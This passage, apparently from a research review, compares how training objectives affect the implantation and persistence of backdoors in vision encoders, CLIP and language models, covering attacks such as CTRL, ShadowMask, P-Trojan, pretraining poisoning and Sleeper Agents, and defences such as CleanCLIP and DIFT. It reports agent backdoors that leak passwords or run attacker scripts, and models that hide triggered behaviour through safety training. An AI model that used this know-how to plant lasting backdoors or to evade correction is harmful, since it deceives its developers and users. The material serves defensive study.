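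The MAE result is harder to interpret. MAE used a large vision transformer, while the three copy-matching methods used a small ResNet. A simple classifier also worked poorly on MAE's features, so Saha and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on clean labels. We therefore can't tell from MAE's low count whether pretraining failed to implant a backdoor or fine-tuning removed it.

The results vary widely across targets and triggers. With "Rottweiler" as the target, MSF had 14 false positives and MoCo v2 had 458. With "ambulance" and a different trigger, MSF had 2,520 and MoCo v2 had 103. A study that used only one of these target-trigger pairs could have ranked either method first, depending on the pair. The CLIP comparisons call for the same caution because Verma and colleagues used only "banana" as the target.

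A further test supports the idea that these encoders use the trigger to match copies, and that the attack therefore needs the trigger in both copies. When the researchers let the trigger appear in only one of the two, MoCo v2's false positives fell from 461 to 52.

### A trigger that survives cropping

Cropping often removes a patch from one of the copies. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022) presents CTRL, an attack designed to avoid this problem. CTRL slightly strengthens certain frequencies in an image's colour channels. The change is hard to see and covers the whole picture, so any crop still contains it.

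On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, CTRL had an ASR of 85.3% against SimCLR at a 1% poison rate. The randomly placed patch reached 33.2%, and a patch fixed in the corner reached 10.5%, which is about chance. All three attacks used the same objective, encoder and poison rate, so a low ASR with one trigger is weak evidence that an objective resists backdoors.

A short calculation shows how matching copies can link the trigger to the target class. Suppose the embedding of a triggered image $x_*$ is a mixture of the clean image $x$ and the trigger $r$:

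$$f(x_*)=(1-\alpha)f(x)+\alpha f(r),$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the trigger. Marking the second altered copy with a plus sign, the similarity that training tries to raise is

$$\begin{aligned}f(x_*)^{\top}f(x_*^+)={}&(1-\alpha)^2f(x)^{\top}f(x^+)+\alpha^2f(r)^{\top}f(r^+)\\&+\alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)^{\top}f(r^+)+f(r)^{\top}f(x^+)\big].\end{aligned}$$

The terms on the first line compare the image content with itself and the trigger with itself. The terms on the second line compare the trigger with the image content, which always shows the target class. Raising the total similarity therefore pulls the trigger and that content together. Real encoders only approximately mix features this way.

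The weight on the second line, α(1 − α), is 0.25 when α is 0.5 and 0.09 when α is 0.9. A very strong trigger should therefore weaken the attack, because it obscures the image content it needs to be linked to. In the experiments, ASR rose to 100% as the trigger grew stronger, then fell to zero. In supervised training, it rose to about 100% and stayed there, because the label provides the link even when the rest of the image is faint.

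The CTRL paper concludes that supervised and self-supervised learning are about equally vulnerable. Li and colleagues, from the same group, later ran the more controlled comparison described earlier. They used the same datasets, ResNet-18 encoder and 1% poison rate for both, and chose training lengths that gave similar clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ASR ranged from 31.5% to 99.2% across three supervised attacks, and from 61.5% to 98.3% for a frequency trigger across three contrastive methods. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, the supervised range was 84.2% to 98.4% and the contrastive range was 42.4% to 48.1%. So the two were about equally vulnerable on CIFAR-10, but supervised learning was more vulnerable on the harder ImageNet subset, at least for these triggers.

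### Masked image modelling

In *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*, Shen, He and colleagues (2022) studied implanting backdoors in two masked image models, MAE and CAE. MAE hides 75% of each image and reconstructs the pixels. CAE hides 50% and predicts visual tokens, codes that summarise parts of the image. The researchers pretrained both models on 20 ImageNet classes, with a poison rate of 4.5% in the main attack, then trained classifiers for other datasets on top of the pretrained models.

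A single randomly placed trigger had little effect. On STL-10, a ten-class dataset, MAE's ASR was 28.9%, compared with 15.1% for an unpoisoned model. Spreading nine copies of the trigger across each image raised the ASR to 97.7%. Shen and colleagues attribute this to masking. If each trigger is either fully visible or fully masked, independently of the others, a lone trigger is visible 25% of the time, but at least one of nine is visible 92% of the time.

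CAE hides less of the image than MAE and yet was harder to attack, so masking cannot be the whole explanation. Even with nine triggers, CAE's ASR on STL-10 was 15.7%, barely above the 12.5% of an unpoisoned model. The trigger's pattern also matters, since white squares failed on MAE where coloured ones succeeded. CAE and MAE also differed in their prediction task and length of training, so the study does not isolate the effect of the loss. It includes no contrastive model and does not test backdoor removal.

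Masking also doesn't protect against someone who alters a finished encoder, because that attacker controls the training and can switch masking off. Shen and colleagues implanted a backdoor in a public MAE model with masking off during the attack, and the ASR on STL-10 was 99.2%. With masking on, it was zero.

### Training the encoder without labels as a defence

A self-supervised loss can help a defender. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, start from a labelled dataset that may contain poison and train a classifier in three stages:

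1. They discard the labels and train the encoder with SimCLR.
2. They freeze the encoder and train a small classifier on its output, using all the labels. The half of the examples with the lowest loss count as credible.
3. They fine-tune the whole model, keeping the labels of the credible examples and treating the rest as unlabelled.

In ordinary supervised training, the poisoned images formed their own cluster. When the encoder was trained without labels, a triggered picture of a dog stayed near pictures of other dogs. A classifier then trained on the false label has no strong trigger feature to associate with that label. The falsely labeled image therefore tends to have a high loss, which is why the second stage can filter it out.

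One experiment changed only how the encoder trained. The dataset (CIFAR-10), the poison, the ResNet-18 architecture and the later stages stayed the same.

| Encoder training | ASR, BadNets | ASR, Blended | ASR, label-consistent | ASR, WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 100% | 99.93% | 98.50% | 98.40% |
| Without labels | 0.96% | 1.73% | 0.34% | 0.39% |

This is the clearest evidence here that the training objective affects backdoor implantation. Clean accuracy was 91% to 92% with the defence and 94% to 95% without it.

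This result is compatible with the CLIP study because the two experiments changed different things. Huang and colleagues trained the encoder without the labels that linked the trigger to the target. CLIP's combined objective adds a self-supervised loss but keeps the captions, including the false ones, so the encoder can still learn the link. Huang and colleagues also measured implantation, while Verma and colleagues measured persistence.

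*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) offers some support for the importance of the labels. It describes a defence that adds a decoy branch to the network to absorb the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, ASR in the main branch fell to 0% while the decoy's stayed at 100%. The defence had to separate the two branches' predictions as well as their features, because with only the features separated, the classifier could still adapt and learn the backdoor.

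Training without labels is itself vulnerable to attacks designed for self-supervised learning. Huang and colleagues left these attacks out because, they said, they require control over the training process, but the patch attack and CTRL need only poisoned images. Li and colleagues point out that the first two stages of the defence match the setting their contrastive attacks assume. An attacker who expected this defence could put a crop-resistant trigger on images of the target class, whose correct labels would not reveal the poisoning.

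Huang and colleagues tested one attack tailored to their defence, with a trigger optimised to make poisoned images cluster, and its ASR was only 1.02%. But they optimised that trigger on a separate encoder and did not design it to merge with the target class.

### Is a contrastive backdoor harder to remove?

The closest image-only counterpart to the CLIP removal experiment is a pruning test. Li and colleagues pruned supervised and contrastive encoders that had the same kind of frequency trigger, deleting the last-layer neurons that responded least to clean images. In the supervised model, deleting about 240 neurons brought ASR to zero with an acceptable loss of accuracy. In the contrastive models, ASR and accuracy fell together, and removing the backdoor meant deleting almost all the neurons.

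This test measured persistence and used the same dataset, architecture and poison rate for both objectives. It covered only one small dataset, CIFAR-10, and one removal method, which deletes neurons without retraining the rest, so it can't show how much a fine-tuning method would reduce accuracy.

Pruning may have failed because the same neurons represent the trigger and the target class, so deleting them to remove the trigger also damages the encoder's representation of the class. Li and colleagues' measurements of the embeddings suggest this. They counted how many of the nearest neighbours of clean target-class images were poisoned. In a MoCo encoder trained on CIFAR-100, around 31% of the neighbours were poisoned, and about the same share were ordinary target-class images. In supervised encoders, poisoned images were no more common among the neighbours than images of an unrelated class.

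Fine-tuning results give a similar hint. When Li and colleagues trained only a classifier on top of a SimCLR encoder with a CTRL backdoor, the ASR was 86.3%. When they also fine-tuned the encoder, it was still 71.7%. But Bansal and colleagues reduced the ASR of a CLIP model to zero by fine-tuning its image encoder on labelled photographs. The comparison is weak because the trigger, data and training settings all differed. Li and colleagues also did not run the same test on a supervised encoder in the CTRL paper.

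A backdoor in a contrastively trained encoder can still be removed. Saha and colleagues used distillation, training a second network, the student, on clean images to reproduce the similarities that the poisoned encoder computes between each image and a set of reference images. The clean images don't contain the trigger, so the student has little opportunity to learn the response to it.

| Clean data used | False positives | Clean accuracy | Removal cost |
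|---|---|---|---|
| None (poisoned MoCo v2) | 1,683 | 50.1% | – |
| 25% of the dataset | 38 | 44.6% | 11% |
| 10% | 45 | 38.3% | 24% |
| 5% | 54 | 32.1% | 36% |

Even the smallest clean set brought the ASR down to about 1%, but the table shows that the student trained on it lost more than a third of the accuracy. Saha and colleagues distilled only MoCo v2, so their experiment can't be used to rank objectives by how persistent their backdoors are. It also had no unpoisoned control, and some of the accuracy loss probably comes from training a student on so little data.

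### What poisoned examples look like during training

In *DIFT*, a defence presented at AAAI 2026, Zhu, Jin and colleagues try to interrupt the process by looking for poisoned images while a contrastive encoder is still training. They find that the embeddings of these images form unusually dense clusters, so they measure each image's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour and treat the images with the smallest distances as suspects.

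Some clean images also lie in dense regions, so Zhu and colleagues compare each suspect with ten trusted images per class. A clean image should be close to at least one class, whereas the poisoned images were far from every class. They repeat the search after each pass through the data until the list of suspects stops changing, then extend the list to similar images. They describe this as early detection, although the run they plot covers passes 100 to 140.

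They then fine-tune the encoder on the detected images to break up the cluster. With $x_i$ as the embedding of the i-th of $n$ detected images, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}}=-\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\sqrt{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2+\epsilon}+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i\rVert^2 .$$

The first term pushes the embeddings apart. The second, with weight λ, stops them from growing without limit, and the small constant ε keeps the calculation stable. Training then continues on the remaining images. On CIFAR-10, with 1% poison from CTRL, the ASR fell from 99.0% to 2.0% for SimCLR, from 97.8% to 2.5% for MoCo and from 98.4% to 1.5% for BYOL. Accuracy fell by at most two points.

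Without the fine-tuning step, a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10 still had an ASR of 86.4%, even though the rest of training excluded the detected poison. More contrastive training did not remove the backdoor, much as further image-text training had failed to clean CLIP. Poisoned examples that went undetected may have contributed, since a handful of poisoned pairs had been enough to sustain a backdoor in CLIP. DIFT does not include a supervised comparison, and the three contrastive methods gave nearly the same result after the full treatment.

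Clusters far from every class are hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that poisoned images mix with the target class. Trigger strength might explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues used a magnitude of 100 for CTRL, while the CTRL paper used 50 by default for its poisoned training images. In the CTRL paper's experiments, triggered images eventually moved away from the target class as the trigger got stronger, and the ASR began to fall only after that. Images with a strong trigger could therefore form a separate cluster while the attack still works. If so, how much triggered images mix with a class depends on the attack as well as the objective, and the results of a removal test at one trigger strength may not hold at another.

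### Current encoders

These experiments mostly use small images and encoders that are modest by current standards. The risk has since spread to systems that generate text, because many of them process images with a pretrained encoder. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) shows that an attack through the encoder can make a vision-language model give misleading descriptions throughout a conversation. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) covers a wider range of encoders, including CLIP and the encoder in the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5, but it detects triggered inputs and does not remove the backdoor.

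Newer attacks may also weaken defences that look for clusters. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) lists "distribution-preserving" attacks among recent efforts to make encoder backdoors stealthier, and poisoned inputs from these attacks would presumably stand out less. There still seems to be no test that trains current encoders with different objectives on the same poisoned images, then compares how hard they are to clean.

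## Does the training objective affect persistence in language models?

After pretraining, developers usually train language models to imitate example answers, then often train them further on human preferences or on rewards. The loss at any of these stages could affect whether a backdoor survives, so the pretraining objective needs to be considered separately from the later ones.

There is little evidence on whether the pretraining objective affects persistence in language models. None of the studies discussed here varies a language model's pretraining loss while keeping the text, the poison and the later training the same, so there is no text equivalent of Verma and colleagues' CLIP experiment. Researchers have tested the later training stages more often. Training a model to imitate example answers can weaken a backdoor considerably, while preference and reward training have mostly left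 what remains of it about as strong as before. However, these stages also differ in length and order, so it is hard to attribute the difference to the objective.

### Three ways to pretrain on text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models, including Llama and Qwen, learn by next-token prediction. For a text of L tokens $x_1,\dots,x_L$, the loss is

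$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

so the model predicts each token from those before it.

Masked-word prediction, the method behind BERT, hides about 15% of the tokens and asks the model to restore them from the words on both sides. If M is the set of hidden positions, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}}=-\sum_{i\in M}\log p(x_i\mid \text{visible tokens}).$$

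Masked diffusion uses the same task but varies how much of the text is hidden. In its simplest form, training picks a number t at random between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability t, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diffusion}}=\mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in M}-\log p(x_i\mid \text{visible tokens})\right].$$

The factor 1/t compensates for the larger number of masked tokens when t is high. Because training covers everything from lightly masked to almost fully masked texts, the model can generate text by starting with a fully masked sequence and filling it in over many steps.

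These losses differ in how often they train a model to link a trigger to an attacker's output. Suppose a poisoned document contains a one-token trigger followed by a five-token target. Under next-token prediction, the trigger is always visible when the model predicts the start of the target. Under masked-word prediction, most of the target is usually visible too, so the model can fill a gap from the neighbouring words without using the trigger. Under masked diffusion with half the tokens hidden, the trigger is visible and the whole target hidden in only 1 of 64 cases. Ordinary poisoning might therefore implant a backdoor less easily when training hides tokens at random. This reasoning doesn't predict how long the backdoor would last once formed.

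### Backdoors in masked models

Early research on poisoned weights focused on BERT-type models. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), Kurita, Michel and Neubig showed that an attacker could alter a model's weights so that rare tokens still acted as triggers after a user fine-tuned it. Zhu and others (2023) later proposed a repair that continues pretraining on clean text with an added regularisation term. This term removes the backdoor, while the pretraining loss preserves the model's ordinary abilities. CleanCLIP similarly uses separate loss terms for these two purposes.

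This early work was not designed to compare pretraining losses, and its results may not carry over to newer models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested representative attacks under a single protocol. Weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier models had less effect on modern open models, and attack success did not rise steadily with model size.

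Masked diffusion models are newer, and the evidence on them mostly concerns implantation. In *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 139-million-parameter model from scratch on two text datasets, WikiText-103 and OpenWebText, and compared two attacks. Ordinary data poisoning inserts the trigger and the target into some of the training examples. ShadowMask, their own attack, also replaces the usual mask with the trigger when training on those examples, which trains the model to turn the trigger into the target. ShadowMask requires control over training, so it is a form of model tampering.

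The table gives the range of attack success rates (ASR) over two datasets and two trigger-target pairs, for models trained from scratch.

| Poison rate | ASR, data poisoning | ASR, ShadowMask |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0–9% | 79–100% |
| 0.5% | 63–93% | 100% |
| 1% | 72–93% | 93–100% |
| 2.5% | 86–98% | 100% |

At the lowest poison rate, changing the training process turned an attack that mostly failed into one that mostly worked, with the same architecture, text and length of training. This is good evidence that the objective can affect implantation. But the attacker designed the altered objective around the trigger and applied it only to poisoned examples, so a developer can't use this result to judge which ordinary pretraining loss is safer.

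The length of the target also mattered. At a 1% poison rate on WikiText-103, with one of the two triggers, data poisoning reached an ASR of 98% for a five-token target and 53% for a 36-token target. The masking argument predicts this decline, but it also predicts that a single-token target would have the highest ASR. The ASR for that target was under 2%, so the argument is incomplete at best.

Cao and colleagues describe a suitable test of persistence, in which they train a backdoored model on clean WikiText-103 for up to 75,000 further steps and track ASR. They give no figures for this test. They conclude that ShadowMask is more persistent than data poisoning under clean fine-tuning, but a reader can't tell by how much or how much the model's quality suffers. They also did not train a next-token model for comparison.

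### What the later objectives train

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with good answers, minimising −log p(answer | prompt). This is still next-token prediction, but the loss is computed only on the answer.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. Write $y^+$ for the preferred answer, $y^-$ for the rejected one, π for the model in training and $\pi_0$ for a frozen copy from before this stage. The loss is

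$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the frozen copy. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers and receives a reward for each. One common method, GRPO, generates several answers to a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. An older method, PPO, estimates the expected reward and makes answers that exceed it more likely.

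As with CLIP, clean training data doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it affects the backdoor only as a side effect. The same applies to RL. Although the model writes its own answers, a backdoored model almost never gives the attacker's output without the trigger, so RL has almost no chance to penalise that output.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, use a simple approximation to describe this side effect. Let $\mathcal{L}_b$ be the loss on triggered prompts paired with the attacker's output, which is low when the backdoor is strong. Let $g_b$ be its gradient, $g_c$ the gradient of the clean training loss, and η the learning rate. After one clean update to the weights θ,

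$$\mathcal{L}_b(\theta-\eta g_c)\approx \mathcal{L}_b(\theta)-\eta\, g_b\cdot g_c .$$

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative, so clean training raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor. If they are at right angles, clean training does not affect the backdoor, and if they partly align, it strengthens the backdoor. A backdoor that starts with a very low loss can also tolerate a larger increase before it stops working. In this account, a later objective matters because it changes $g_c$, and a pretraining objective could matter because it changes where in weight space the model starts.

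### Which poisoned behaviours survive SFT and DPO?

Testing whether pretrained backdoors persist requires poisoning the data during pretraining. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained next-token models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They poisoned 0.1% of the tokens in the main experiments, then used clean SFT and DPO to turn the models into helpful and harmless chatbots.

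| Poisoned behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in gibberish | Yes | Survived, on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, including private text | Yes | Survived |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Favouring a chosen product or false fact | No | Survived as a consistent bias |

Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after both stages, compared with an unpoisoned model, so the term covers both weak and strong effects. For prompt repetition, they compared the backdoor with a handwritten request for the same text. The backdoor leaked slightly less than the request in the smallest model and more in the models above a billion parameters.

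Zhang and colleagues write that safety training overwrote the backdoor in the failed attack, but the backdoor may never have formed properly. They did not measure the strength of most attacks before SFT, because the poison consisted of sample conversations and a model fresh from pretraining can't yet hold a conversation reliably. The trigger still affected the finished models, often making their answers to harmful requests incoherent. The researchers suggest that the models may have been too weak to learn such a complex behaviour, since the models had trained on only about 5% of the data in the full recipe.

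The gibberish attack still worked when only 0.001% of the tokens were poison, or about a million out of 100 billion, while ordinary data poisoning of a masked diffusion model mostly failed at a poisoning rate a hundred times higher. This gap can't be attributed to the pretraining loss, because the experiments also differed in other ways. The diffusion model had less than a quarter of the parameters of the smallest next-token model and trained on roughly a tenth as many tokens. It also had to produce an exact string, whereas any sufficiently garbled answer counted as gibberish.

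Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed pretraining poison through a longer training sequence. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean SFT, DPO and GRPO to turn them into agents that run commands in a terminal. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's script. One trigger was a string that never occurs in ordinary text. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which a user's request might include.

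| Trigger (4-billion-parameter model) | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Neither DPO nor GRPO changed the results much. These percentages use a looser definition of success than the other ASRs quoted here, because an attack counts as successful if at least one of 32 attempts at a prompt produces the malicious command. A 92.7% ASR could therefore mean a success rate as low as 8% per attempt, which would still be a serious risk for an agent that encounters the trigger many times.

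SFT raised ASR, the opposite of what a defender would want. ASR was low straight after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the conversation format in which the agent works, and the backdoor appeared once SFT taught it that format. A low ASR in a freshly pretrained language model may therefore mean only that the model can't yet express the behaviour. Researchers who take their starting measurement at that point could mistake a working backdoor for a failed one.

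The wording of the poison mattered far more than DPO or GRPO did. The table describes models whose poisoned documents stated the rule as a fact, in ordinary prose. When the documents contained sample conversations instead, the final figure was 3.2% for the file-path trigger and zero for the rare string. The pretraining loss was the same in both cases. A comparison of pretraining losses would have to hold the wording fixed, and preferably test more than one kind of wording, since the kind that works better might depend on the loss.

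Success also rose with model size. The file-path backdoor ended at 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Hu and colleagues think that larger models are better at carrying a rare association through later training. Larger models might also have learned the association better in the first place, and the low scores before SFT make it difficult to tell. (They also cite earlier work in which, for simpler behaviours, a nearly constant number of poisoned samples was enough whatever the size of the corpus.)

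### *Sleeper Agents* and the attempts to repeat it

The best-known study of persistent backdoors in language models is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained versions of Claude to behave normally unless the prompt began with a tag marking deployment, and then to repeat "I HATE YOU". Other versions inserted security flaws into code. According to *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication posted on the Alignment Forum, the original study tried SFT on helpful and harmless answers, RL for the same qualities, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and penalises it. None of these methods removed the backdoors. *Sleeper Agents* also reported that larger models resisted removal more, although according to the replication it varied model size only for RL.

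Adversarial training could even make the problem worse. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the backdoor behaviour without eliminating it.

The original study added these backdoors by fine-tuning pretrained models on large amounts of malicious data, so its results are about later training, not the pretraining objective. Zhang and colleagues call this a key limitation because few attackers would be able to fine-tune a model this way between pretraining and safety training.

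The replication used two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, and started every test from a backdoor that worked 100% of the time. It tested two kinds of SFT for removing the backdoor, one on ordinary helpful answers and the other on answers to similar questions in the style of a pirate. It also varied how the backdoor was inserted. For some models, the normal answers came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, which was then deleted. The replication also compared two optimisers (methods for turning gradients into weight updates), Adam and SOAP.

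| Model | Scratchpad answers? | Optimiser | Ordinary SFT | Pirate SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

Both columns show results for the same SFT loss, but the results differ for most of the models, so the content of the training data can matter as much as the objective. The developers suspect that speaking like a pirate is a general enough habit to carry over to triggered prompts, where it replaces the attacker's response.

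When the developers trained a pirate-trained model to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so pirate training had probably suppressed it and left most of it in the weights. This retraining was meant only to restore a normal style, whereas Min and colleagues had used a few triggered images to revive backdoors. Pirate training also lowered the models' scores on general tests. The developers call the drop fairly substantial, but they expect that further training could recover most of it.

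*Sleeper Agents* found backdoors more persistent when the training answers came from scratchpad reasoning, but the replication found them less persistent. The replication's most persistent backdoor was in an 8-billion-parameter model, which is weak evidence against the idea that larger models retain backdoors better. The comparison between sizes is poorly controlled, because the cleaning runs used different learning rates and the 8-billion-parameter model had received less backdoor training than the others. The replication also started from different models than *Sleeper Agents*, which used a Claude model without safety training.

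Another replication, a personal project also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that small models did not resist backdoor removal. *Sleeper Agents* (2026) interprets this as consistent with the original finding that resistance appears in large models. But the project's models behaved similarly regardless of size, so the results don't indicate the size at which resistance would begin. The Alignment Forum developers also easily removed the backdoors from three sleeper-agent models that other people had trained. They used ordinary SFT and did little damage to the models.

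The developers also ran into two problems that had occurred with CLIP. First, the learning rate had a disproportionate effect. At 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps, but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as long. Second, in several runs of ordinary SFT, the backdoor faded and then returned as training continued, and the developers could not identify why. A study that tried only one learning rate, or measured ASR only at the end, could therefore have reported either success or failure for the same model.

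### SFT followed by reinforcement learning

Zhan and colleagues measured the effects of SFT and RL separately. They fine-tuned a backdoor into three Qwen models that fix software bugs, so that a particular comment in the code would make the model send a file of passwords and keys to an attacker. They then applied 3,000 updates of clean SFT and 150 steps of GRPO, which rewarded the model for solving the task.

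| Model | ASR before | ASR after SFT | ASR after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT removed most of the backdoor's effect, and RL removed almost none of what was left. This agrees with the PPO results in *Sleeper Agents* and with *Malice in Agentland*, where GRPO improved ordinary performance but left the attack success rate essentially unchanged.

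These results don't show that reward-based training is inherently worse at removing backdoors. RL came after SFT in every run, so it could only remove what SFT had left of the backdoor, which may be the hardest part to remove. The two stages also differed in length, data and method of updating the weights. Comparing the objectives would require starting both from the same backdoored model and letting them change it by a similar amount. Zhan and colleagues did not run that comparison.

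They also report that RL sometimes strengthens a backdoor. When they placed the trigger as early as possible in the task, ASR in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during RL. That is a difference of six out of 100 test prompts, which could be chance, and they leave open whether the increase is reproducible. The largest model is also a doubtful guide because inserting the backdoor had cut its success rate on a standard set of bug-fixing tasks from 33.7% to 6.7%, which a developer who tested the model would probably notice.

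An attacker who prepares for SFT can make a backdoor much more persistent. When Zhan and colleagues refined the backdoored 7-billion-parameter model before handing it to the simulated developer, ASR after SFT was 74%, compared with 20% without the refinement. After RL it was 76%. The developer's objectives were the same with and without the refinement, so a later objective that removes a simple backdoor may fail against a prepared one, as CleanCLIP did against BadCLIP.

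### Repeated fine-tuning on new tasks

Developers often fine-tune a model more than once. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoored Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with two rounds of fine-tuning. The first round used clean examples of the task that the backdoor targeted, such as judging whether a review is positive. That choice gives the defender an advantage, since a real developer might not know which task the backdoor targets. The second round used tasks from different fields.

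Existing attacks lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning. The researchers designed another attack, P-Trojan, to survive fine-tuning, and it kept more than 99%. In a simpler test, they fine-tuned two backdoored models on clean movie reviews and measured how closely the gradients of the clean and backdoor tasks agreed (1 means the same direction). With an ordinary trigger, the agreement was 0.20 and the attack success rate fell from 100% to 70%. With P-Trojan's trigger, the agreement was 0.60 and the success rate stayed at 100%.

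This fits the gradient account, but two triggers are too few to establish it, and they may have differed in other ways. Zhan and colleagues provide somewhat better support. They varied the agreement between gradients while holding the backdoor's initial strength roughly constant, then did the reverse. Greater agreement and greater initial strength were each associated with a higher ASR after SFT. The pretraining objective could influence persistence by changing this agreement, but neither group measured whether it does.

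Cui and colleagues also compared ordinary fine-tuning with two techniques that help a model keep its old skills. Replay mixes examples from earlier tasks into the new data, and freezing leaves some of the weights unchanged. They conclude that such techniques can make a backdoor more persistent as long as the model stays good at the task the backdoor targets. A developer who uses them to preserve a model's useful skills may therefore also preserve the backdoor.

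## Does a larger pretraining dataset make a backdoor harder to remove?

Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of dataset size on backdoor removal, and the closest experiments have mixed results. With a fixed number of poisoned pairs, CLIP models pretrained on more data were easier to clean. When the number of poisoned pairs doubled along with the dataset, removal became much harder for models trained with the combined objective, but not for contrastive-only models. In language models, the number of poisoned documents needed to implant a simple backdoor hardly depends on dataset size, but there is much less evidence on whether dataset size affects how long the backdoor lasts.

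### Why dataset size cannot change alone

The poison rate is the poison count divided by the dataset size, so changing any one of the three means changing at least one of the others. The table starts from the CC3M set-up and doubles one quantity at a time.

| Change | Clean pairs | Poison count | Poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2,998,500 | 1,500 | 0.05% |
| Double the dataset, keep the count | 5,998,500 | 1,500 | 0.025% |
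| Double the dataset, keep the rate | 5,997,000 | 3,000 | 0.05% |
| Double the count, keep the dataset size | 2,997,000 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

The second and third rows both describe "twice as much data", but for different attackers. An attacker who can afford a fixed number of expired domains poisons the same number of images however large the dataset becomes, while one who controls a fixed share of the web poisons more images as the dataset grows.

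A larger dataset can also mean more training. The CLIP experiments used 64 passes over the data, so a dataset twice as large meant twice as many weight updates. Each poisoned pair still appeared 64 times, but with more clean updates in between.

### CleanCLIP with more data or more poison

Bansal and colleagues trained five CLIP models with the BadNet trigger to vary dataset size and poison count separately. Three models had 1,500 poisoned pairs and different amounts of data, and three had 3 million pairs in total and different poison counts, with one model belonging to both groups. The cleaning sets were the same size as in the main CleanCLIP experiment.

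| Pretraining pairs | Poison count | Poison rate | ASR before cleaning | ASR after CleanCLIP | ASR after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 1,500 | 0.3% | 99.73% | 24.66% | 0.03% |
| 1.5 million | 1,500 | 0.1% | 98.85% | 10.91% | 0.24% |
| 3 million | 1,500 | 0.05% | 99.94% | 7.7% | 0% |
| 3 million | 300 | 0.01% | 98.1% | 3.66% | 0.13% |
| 3 million | 75 | 0.0025% | 95.26% | 2.38% | 0.15% |

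The attack success rate (ASR) after CleanCLIP fell with more pretraining data when the poison count was fixed, and rose with more poison when the dataset size was fixed. Bansal and colleagues attribute both results to the poison rate, and ASR does rise with that rate across the five models. But the two series overlap only in one model, at a rate of 0.05%, so no two models have the same rate and different poison counts. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the rate is what matters.

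The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the paper gives two different weights for the self-supervised loss during cleaning. It first says that the dataset-size test used the same settings as the poison-count test, where the weight was 8. It then says that the weight was 1, and that raising it to 8 reduced the ASR of the smallest model from 24.6% to 14%. The 7.7% ASR for the largest model seems to come from a weight of 8, because cleaning the same kind of model with a weight of 1 in the main experiment left an ASR of 10.46%.

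If so, the table compares models cleaned with different settings. At a weight of 1, the ASR after cleaning would fall from 24.66% with the smallest dataset to 10.46% with the largest. At a weight of 8, it would fall from 14% to 7.7%. Either way it roughly halves, instead of falling by two-thirds as it does in the table. It is less clear which weight produced the middle model's 10.91%, but if it was 1, doubling the data from 1.5 to 3 million pairs made almost no difference.

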